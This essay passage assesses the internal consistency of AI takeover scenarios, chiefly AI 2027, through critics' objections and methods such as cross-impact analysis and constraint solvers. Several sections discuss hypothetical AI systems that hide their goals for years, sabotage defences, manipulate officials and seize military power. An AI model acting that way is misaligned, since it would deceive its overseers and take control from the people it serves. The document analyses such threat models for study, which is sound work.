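Claim 2 isn't in the text, and Buterin says only that it is an implicit assumption of the story. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China acquire impressive new defences, including missile interceptors and drones that hunt other drones. But AI systems design these defences, and humans have given up much of their control over them. Claim 2 can therefore be true only of the defences that humans control. Those could stay weak despite the new medicine, because people can take a cure that they couldn't make themselves.

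Buterin supports something like claim 4 by arguing that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in our buildings. His argument requires the second-strongest AI to be on our side, but in the story Consensus-1 "has no rival".

### What happened to the other companies?

Kokotajlo (2025) replied, "I don't see the contradiction," in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion. As far as he remembered, the story didn't say what happened to OpenBrain's competitors. He filled this in with his "headcanon" (unofficial details a fan believes about a story), in which the leading AI systems and their companies take over, join or crush their rivals in 2028. Almost all the new technology then comes from systems working towards the same hidden goals, and they sabotage any defence that would get in their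 way.

This answers the charge of contradiction by describing how claims 1 and 3 could be true while claim 4 is false, but the story doesn't include that answer. Early on, *AI 2027* has other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. The race ending never explains how the American ones stop mattering, although the outcome depends on it. Stopping every rival was also the step that most divided Mowshowitz's readers.

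Buterin lists three conditions that his defences need: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The first condition fails in the story, and the third probably does too, because by 2030 Consensus-1 has achieved "total capture of government and media". So by his own account, his defences wouldn't save the people in *AI 2027*, though he can still dispute whether the capture is realistic.

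Buterin makes a similar argument about software. The story has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't produce secure code, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the story makes out. This overlooks the possibility that they can but don't want to. Abram Demski pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that an alliance of the best AI systems could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version.

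Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested a test that might catch them doing that. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence against the AI.

Kokotajlo thought this would fail for the same reason similar pressure on OpenAI fails today. He argued that outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to avoid gaining unaccountable power, and quite possibly it would be doing none of them, but people wouldn't agree on what that proved. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenAI would probably respond if the US government and most of society insisted, and that OpenBrain's staff have that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he had imagined one where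 the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

This part of the dispute is about how people would behave, so neither side can settle it by finding a contradiction. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep simple. He also agreed that a friendly AI could prepare against any particular method of attack, but he expected one that was six months behind to lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

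Kokotajlo then challenged Buterin to write a counter-story of a few pages, in which the AI systems win the trust of companies and governments but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defensive tools, since perhaps nobody could build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. This is a fair test, because a counter-story can contain an unnoticed contradiction as easily as a takeover story can.

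The authors did add a clarification to *AI 2027* in November 2025, but it concerns the date. They explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent. If the chance is 20% for 2027 and 10% for each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until 2030.

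### Materials and logistics

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) makes two objections to extinction scenarios, using *AI 2027* as the main example. The first is that such scenarios have tens of thousands of words on misaligned superintelligence but cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs".

This is generous in the case of *AI 2027*. The killing takes up one paragraph of about 90 words, which also covers the three months before it and the fate of the survivors. The paragraph names the kind of weapon, so it isn't a pure placeholder. But Kaveh has found a gap, because the paragraph doesn't explain how Consensus-1 prepares a worldwide attack without anyone finding out. *AI 2027* sets a higher standard for itself in the part set in October 2027, which says that much of the project's value would be lost by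 just claiming that an intelligent system would find a way to win.

Kaveh's second complaint is that the scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that someone can hack. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that a secret worldwide operation "presupposes impossible logistics". This is an objection about realism, although the word "impossible" suggests a conflict with physics. Kaveh concludes that the scenarios are "highly unrealistic", and how long it takes to move material depends on the ships, mines and factories that exist at the start.

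*AI 2027* doesn't ignore materials. A box on the robot economy describes converting existing factories, as many countries did in the Second World War, and building mining robots before the economy needs them. It then considers how fast such an economy could double:

- The human economy takes about 20 years.
- A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.
- Some plants and insects take only weeks.

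The authors think the robot economy might eventually match plants and insects, but they say twice that this assumes enough raw materials. They noticed the bottleneck that worries Kaveh, and for the fastest growth they assumed the AI would get past it.

We can check some of their numbers. They say growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. This shortens a doubling time of 20 years to seven and a half months, which fits their statement that the robot economy doubles in less than a year. At the end of 2028, the robot economy makes a million robots a month. If output has been doubling every seven and a half months and continues to do so, the total number of robots made reaches about 40 million by early 2030.

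But by early 2030 the robot economy has also filled "large parts of the ocean". A tenth of the ocean is 36 million square kilometres, so even if every robot were at sea, there would be only about one per square kilometre. The claim could still hold if floating factories take up most of the space, or if growth is faster by then. The story doesn't give the number of robots in 2030, so this is not a contradiction, but it shows why a physicist would want more than a paragraph of detail.

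Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that critics ask how software could move from hacking to laboratory work. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, said that a superintelligent AI could trick a person into doing the work, and noted that many researchers already discuss with AI systems which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings everything down. Larsen's answer explains who might do the work, but Xing doubts that it would succeed. His doubt is also about realism, because a consistent story can include an unlikely success.

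Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer, complains in the same article that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. But deriving a contradiction from a claim disproves it, so a critic can't consistently say that a takeover claim is both too vague to test and self-contradictory.

### The reader who couldn't picture HXU

HXU is the AI in Gwern Branwen's story. One technically informed reader, who had read many of the papers the story cites, went through the opening several times and could not form a picture of HXU that fit everything Branwen wrote about it.

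HXU seems to build up its knowledge of the world while working through a series of tasks. If all this happens within a single run of the program, the knowledge is lost when the run ends, and the next run has to start again. A second process outside these runs may try out many variants of the program to find better ones, which would take an enormous number of runs. The reader asked why, if the computers in the story are powerful enough for that, slightly simpler systems hadn't already taken over the world.

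We could argue from this question that the story is contradictory, because nobody could have trained HXU if computing power is scarce, and an earlier system would have taken over first if it is plentiful. The second claim is weak, since earlier systems may have lacked something that HXU gained by chance, and luck does play a part in Branwen's plot.

The reader didn't claim that the story was contradictory, and wondered whether Branwen had meant the technical details to be read so literally. Failing to find a model is much weaker than proving that none exists. Someone who looked for a finite model of our second theory about letters would never find one, although the natural numbers are a model of it. Likewise, a design for HXU that this reader didn't think of may fit every sentence in the story.

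The reader's report still matters, because Branwen wanted to help people imagine a fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural network. If an informed reader can't tell what kind of network HXU is, the story hasn't done this for them. The fault is a gap in the description, which Branwen could fill by specifying what is inside a single run and what carries over to the next.

### Can an AI take over an army?

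Jake Steckler, who commanded a company in the US military, doubts a step that many takeover stories share. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, responds to Ajeya Cotra's account of how agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might end up seizing power by force. Steckler sees three ways to do it, which an AI could combine:

- It takes over weapons that armies already have.
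- It builds its own weapons.
- It persuades or threatens leaders into not fighting back.

The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. Agents that controlled the entire internet and power grid could have disabled almost none of that equipment, because it is operated by people and generally not online. Armed forces also change slowly. US nuclear command systems used a type of floppy disk from the 1970s until 2019.

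This evidence concerns starting conditions, so it bears on realism. It counts strongly against a story in which an AI suddenly seizes today's helicopters, but less against *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons and offers them better ones. Those weapons come from new factories, and the generals accept taking humans out of the decisions.

Steckler would still doubt that an army could change so much in a year or two. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. But American car factories switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War, and *AI 2027* uses this as its precedent. Factories seem to change faster than armies, and the story depends on both changing quickly.

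Steckler argues that a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen together, and doesn't call any single obstacle "insurmountable". Suppose one of the three routes has six steps, each with a 70% chance of working if the earlier ones have. The chance that they all work is about 12%. But a critic who multiplies the steps together should also take account of the other routes, since an AI needs only one to succeed. If all three have a 12% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 31%. They are probably not independent, because an AI caught preparing for one would find the others harder too.

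### Gradual takeovers without opposition

Some takeover stories involve no attack. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a future in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for leaving out how societies react.

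In both scenarios, each problem makes the others worse. Jedlička's main complaint is that neither includes *negative* feedback, in which a problem provokes a response that reduces it, as when people who lose their jobs organise and demand new laws. As a result, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which would be odd given how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

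How people react also depends on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks that expectations about AI could similarly cause great upheaval before the most advanced systems exist, and calls this a "social singularity".

None of this shows that the scenarios are contradictory, because a society can fail to resist, or resist and lose. Jedlička calls the forecasts unlikely and wants people to consider a wider range of futures, which amounts to proposing counter-stories. The scenarios do leave out reactions from society, and if these would be strong, the scenarios are also unrealistic.

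Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model, one of those Jedlička criticises, describes AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. They state openly that it allows for "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička replies that such unhindered progress is highly unlikely. That is a good reason not to use the model as a forecast, but it doesn't make the model inconsistent.

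*AI 2027* does better on this point. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The opposition nearly succeeds, since the committee votes only 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It fades later because the feared disasters don't happen and the economy booms. The story includes the mechanism that Jedlička found missing elsewhere, though readers may doubt that the public would calm down so quickly.

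### An objection that *AI 2027* survives

Writers can sometimes answer an objection to a takeover story by showing that the plot doesn't need the disputed ability. Many people doubt that an AI could type a message persuasive enough to make someone betray their country. *AI 2027* addresses this doubt in a box on "superpersuasion". It says such persuasion may be possible, but leaves it out of the story because this is uncertain. It also says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

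We can test this by replacing Agent-5's political skill with a lobbyist's and going through the main steps:

- *The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom.* Most members had already decided that it was probably safe, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.
- *Politicians follow its advice.* The advice is excellent, and they can see the results.
- *The public accepts it.* People who lose their jobs receive generous support.

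None of these steps requires irresistible messages, so the objection doesn't refute the story. The story still assumes that Agent-5 is very good at economics and engineering, and that it hides its goals for more than two years.

This also weakens Buterin's proposal that everyone should have a personal AI that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. Such a tool would help against trickery, but most of Agent-5's advice is good. The tool might notice that Agent-5 plays down arguments against its own interests, but human lobbyists do that too. Kokotajlo adds that in the story no other company has an AI that is both nearly as capable as Agent-5 and trustworthy, so nobody could supply the tool.

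### How many objections allege a contradiction?

The table sorts the main objections by what the critic alleges and gives a verdict on each.

| Objection | What it alleges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin: medicine advances in *AI 2027*, but defences don't. | A contradiction | A gap, because the story doesn't say what happened to rival companies |
| Kaveh: the killing takes up only a few vague paragraphs. | A gap | A gap |
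| Kaveh: moving materials and preparing in secret would be too hard. | Lack of realism | Unsettled, because the story assumes some of the answer |
| A reader of Branwen's story: no picture of HXU fits all the facts. | A gap | A gap, with no proof that HXU is impossible |
| Steckler: an AI would struggle to gain military power. | Lack of realism | Strong against seizing existing weapons, weaker against building new ones |
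| Jedlička: gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. | A gap | A gap, and perhaps a lack of realism |
| Sceptics of superpersuasion: no message could make people betray their country. | Lack of realism | Doesn't affect *AI 2027*, which doesn't rely on it |

Of the seven objections, one is that a story contradicts itself, three are that a story has a gap, and three are that a story is unrealistic. No critic claims that a story breaks a law of physics, though Kaveh's remark about "impossible logistics" comes close.

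## How could a takeover story be checked for consistency?

Critics have found few contradictions in takeover stories, perhaps because there are few. But they worked mainly by reading, and experiments show that even attentive readers miss a lot.

### What readers miss

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although many know that the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, recount how Erickson and Mattson first tested this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Even after being warned that some questions might be unanswerable, people fell for the flawed ones 52% of the time. The illusion disappeared when the question named Richard Nixon, who has nothing to do with the Bible, instead of Moses.

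An error is easier to miss if it sounds plausible. Many readers would probably accept a takeover story in which an AI seizes Germany's aircraft carriers, although Germany has none. They would be more likely to object if the carriers were Swiss, because Switzerland is landlocked.

Lack of effort explains little of this. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people, who each answered 40 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions were flawed, and every question included an option to say it couldn't be answered. People fell for between 39% and 53% of the flawed questions. In one experiment, the figure was still 52% after the researchers excluded questions about facts the person didn't know. In two others, some people gained or lost 30 cents with each answer. They fell for about 7.8 of the 20 flawed questions, compared with 8.9 for people with no money at stake.

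Readers also miss contradictions within a text. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, gave 180 people stories of about 16 sentences and asked them to judge whether each sentence fitted everything before it. In one story, two men in a park watch people playing a card game, and later one wants to go back to the chess game. Readers noticed only 57% of contradictions like this, and a picture of the card game made no significant difference. In a memory test afterwards, they correctly chose the earlier detail about 70% of the time, so forgetting can't explain every miss.

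A takeover story is much longer, and its contradictions may involve arithmetic or engineering. Using several readers should help. If each missed 43% of the contradictions independently, three readers together would miss about 8%. But readers often overlook the same things, as philosophers did for 35 years with Plantinga's definition of transworld depravity.

### What language models miss

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) tested language models on fairy tales, myths and other short stories. To create a plot hole, they had a model pick a fact from the opening and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. Human checkers confirmed plot holes in 207 of these stories, which the researchers mixed with 207 unaltered ones.

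Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Nine English students were right 76% of the time on a sample of 50 stories, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did equally well on the full set. These stories averaged about 730 words. On a set of stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time.

Most of the students' mistakes came from overlooking details. The models also reported contradictions that weren't there, for example when a character was only bluffing. Such false reports would be a nuisance in takeover stories, where the AI often says one thing and does another.

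Newer models do better. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had experts plant inconsistencies in long documents, and GPT-5 found 64% of them. It also suggested 196 inconsistencies in 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 of these to be real and missed by the papers' authors. A later table in Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* gives 76% for GPT-5.5. For books alone, the figure rose from 52% to 63%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which probably find more.

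Tests on fiction give a similar picture:

- Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini found 550 and raised 72 false alarms. Two professional writers each found far fewer, but they got through 100 stories a day for a dollar each, so a careful editor might do much better.
- In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers confirmed five errors in 36 stories. An automatic judge found four of them and raised four false alarms.

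These scores may not carry over to the contradictions that matter most in a takeover story. Li and colleagues' checker compares passages two at a time, so it could miss a conflict among three claims, like the one about factories and construction crews. Models may also be better at detecting violations of common knowledge than violations of what an author has stipulated. According to *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), they were more sensitive to a rainy day in the desert than to a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. A model might likewise detect that an army is the wrong size but miss a lie by an AI that the author has described as unable to lie.

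For now, models are most useful alongside people. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with an AI tool.

But even a very good search may miss a contradiction, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a story is consistent. To prove that, we need a method that considers the story's claims together.

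### Cross-impact balance analysis

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced *cross-impact balance analysis* in 2006. It tests whether the broad conditions in a scenario support one another:

1. Experts list the important factors and the states that each factor could be in.
2. They score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, often on a scale from −3 to +3.
3. For a given scenario, an analyst adds up the scores that each factor receives from the others.
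4. The scenario passes if the total never favours a different state from the one in the scenario.

Suppose a story about AI has three factors: the race between countries (intense or relaxed), government oversight (strict or loose) and accidents (many or few). The table gives invented scores. Each factor has only two states, so a push towards one is an equal push away from the other.

| Condition | Effect on the race | Effect on oversight | Effect on accidents |
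|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | | 2 towards loose | 1 towards many |
| Relaxed race | | 2 towards strict | 1 towards few |
| Strict oversight | 1 towards relaxed | | 2 towards few |
| Loose oversight | 1 towards intense | | 2 towards many |
| Many accidents | None | 3 towards strict | |
| Few accidents | None | 1 towards loose | |

In our story, the race is intense, oversight is loose and accidents are few, much as in the race ending of *AI 2027* before the killing starts. We can check each factor in turn:

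- *Race:* Loose oversight pushes it 1 towards intense, which fits the story.
- *Oversight:* The intense race and the lack of accidents push it 2 + 1 = 3 towards loose, which also fits.
- *Accidents:* The intense race and loose oversight push them 1 + 2 = 3 towards many. The story says there are few, so it fails.

The author could change the story to include many accidents. But then the accidents push oversight towards strict by 3, while the race pushes it towards loose by only 2, so the story fails again. Of the eight possible combinations, only the one with a relaxed race, strict oversight and few accidents passes.

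The author might reply that the factor should be *known* accidents, and that loose oversight makes these rarer because nobody is looking. If the experts agree and change that score to 2 towards few, the total for accidents becomes 1 towards few, and the original story passes. So a single disputed score can decide the result. The method shows the author and the critic where they disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

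"Consistent" also means something different here than in logic. A scenario that fails is under pressure to change, but it doesn't necessarily contain a contradiction. For example, a government can keep oversight loose for years despite many accidents. There can still be a contradiction in the details of a scenario that passes. The method is therefore better at testing whether a story is realistic than whether it is logically consistent. A takeover story also moves through many situations, so an analyst would have to score each stage separately, and a failed stage may only mean that something should change in the next one.

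Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to a widely used set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Experts had built these scenarios around four main storylines. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the four varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented storylines in which development is highly carbon-intensive.

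The second finding was possible because the method can score combinations that nobody has written a story about. For a later set of climate scenarios, researchers used it to rank about 1.5 million combinations of trends in 13 factors. A similar search might find takeover stories and counter-stories that no author has thought of.

### Constraint checking

A *constraint solver* is a program that takes a list of formulas and searches for values that make them all true. Software engineers use solvers to look for errors in programs, but solvers can also check the dates and quantities in a story for consistency.

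Suppose an AI secretly trains a successor, which then designs a robot. This story has four unknowns: the day training starts (*s*), the day it ends (*e*), the number of chips it uses (*c*), and the day the robot design is ready (*r*). We count days from 1 January, and a chip-day is the work one chip does in a day.

| Claim in the story | Formula |
|---|---|
| Training starts once new chips have arrived on day 60. | s ≥ 60 |
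| Training takes at least 1.2 million chip-days. | c × (e − s) ≥ 1,200,000 |
| To avoid attention, the AI uses at most 8,000 chips. | c ≤ 8,000 |
| The successor then needs at least 60 days to design the robot. | r ≥ e + 60 |
| The design is ready by day 243, the end of August. | r ≤ 243 |

A solver would report that no values fit, and we can confirm this by hand. With 8,000 chips, training takes at least 150 days, so it can't end before day 210, and the design can't be ready before day 270. The contradiction depends on all five claims, so comparing them in pairs wouldn't reveal it.

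Many solvers can also report which formulas conflict, so the author knows which ones to repair. If the AI uses up to 10,000 chips instead, the solver can find a solution: *c* = 10,000, *s* = 60, *e* = 180 and *r* = 240. These four numbers are a model of the five formulas, so the formulas are consistent.

No general test for consistency exists, but a solver can settle particular cases. Here the days and chips are whole numbers within fixed limits, so the solver has only finitely many combinations to rule out. With more complicated formulas, a solver may never reach an answer.

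### What gets lost in translation

The solution proves that the formulas are consistent, but the story contains much more than the formulas. Suppose the author also writes that the company's chief executive knew nothing about the project and that she approved its budget. If the author encodes these claims as two unrelated letters, P and Q, a solver can make both true. To find the problem, it needs a rule that nobody can knowingly approve the budget of a project they have never heard of. The rule has to say "knowingly" because she might have signed the budget without reading it. Frege's objection to Hilbert's method applies here, because someone has to notice how the claims are connected in meaning before they can write the rule.

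A solver that tracks who knows what could help check stories about secrecy. Sclar and colleagues mention one that Aron Davids built in 2022 using *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge. But someone has to turn the story into structured events before the solver can use it.

If the author leaves something open, a solver can also fill it in any way that keeps the story consistent. If the author writes only that "the AI gained control of every army", the solver can make that sentence true without an account of how it happened. Vague stories therefore pass easily, as they do with human readers.

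Translation mistakes can also make a consistent story look contradictory. This is less of a problem, because we can translate the conflicting formulas back into English and check whether they still conflict. When the solver finds a solution instead, there is no short list of formulas to inspect, and the mistake may be a claim that nobody wrote down.

### Possibilities that someone has only stated

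The philosopher Gregor Betz drew a distinction in climate science that helps describe the result of a check. Scientists can show that some possibilities, such as a certain rise in sea level, are consistent with their background knowledge and that others are inconsistent with it. The remaining possibilities are "merely articulated", meaning that someone has stated them but nobody has shown whether they are consistent with that knowledge.

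Most takeover stories start in this last group. We may be able to move a story into the second group by deriving a contradiction from it and what we know. Moving it into the first group is harder. The version with 10,000 chips is consistent with our five formulas, but those formulas are only a tiny part of what we know about computers and robots.

Some of the formulas may also be false. Betz raised this problem for climate models, which rely on assumptions that scientists know to be untrue. Deriving a result from false assumptions may not show that the result is possible. Our second formula has the same weakness, because it implies that doubling the number of chips can halve the training time, but in practice chips lose some time exchanging data with one another. In the version with 10,000 chips, the design is ready only three days before the deadline, so the story fails if training takes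 four days longer than calculated.

An author can deal with this by leaving a margin. If the deadline were the end of December and the story still worked when training took twice as long, a small error in the formula wouldn't matter. But a few safe margins aren't enough to put the story in Betz's first group, because it has to fit everything relevant that we know.

### Checking a whole takeover story

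It isn't clear whether anyone has applied either of these methods to a whole takeover story. Buterin, Kaveh and the other critics of published stories made their arguments in ordinary prose. Sienicki and Sienicki are more systematic in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They divide the routes to catastrophe into steps, such as a failure that spreads and a failed attempt to stop it, and insist that each step needs its own evidence. But they describe their analysis as conceptual and don't carry out a standard engineering failure analysis. They also examine general pathways instead of testing one story's claims against each other.

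Anyone checking *AI 2027* for consistency would first have to decide which text to check. The story doesn't include Kokotajlo's unofficial account of what happened to OpenBrain's rivals. The checkers could leave that account out, in which case a solver could make the rivals disappear for no reason, or they could add it and label it as an addition. They would also need to list their background claims, with a source for each, so that critics could see what the story was checked against.

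Different parts of the story need different methods. A solver could check the number of robots, how fast the economy doubles and how many months each rival is behind. Cross-impact scores would suit public trust, the race with China and the strength of oversight, if the experts included both people who doubt the story and people who like it. Someone who hadn't seen the original text could translate the formulas back into English, and any differences from the original would show where the translation had gone wrong.

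The checkers should also test themselves, as Li and colleagues tested their program. Suppose a colleague secretly plants 20 contradictions in the story, and the checkers find 15 of them along with six that were already there. If the real contradictions are as easy to find as the planted ones, those six are about three quarters of the real total, so the story originally had about eight and about two remain. If the real ones are harder to find, more than two probably remain. The colleague should therefore plant some that are hard to find, including conflicts that appear only when several claims are combined.
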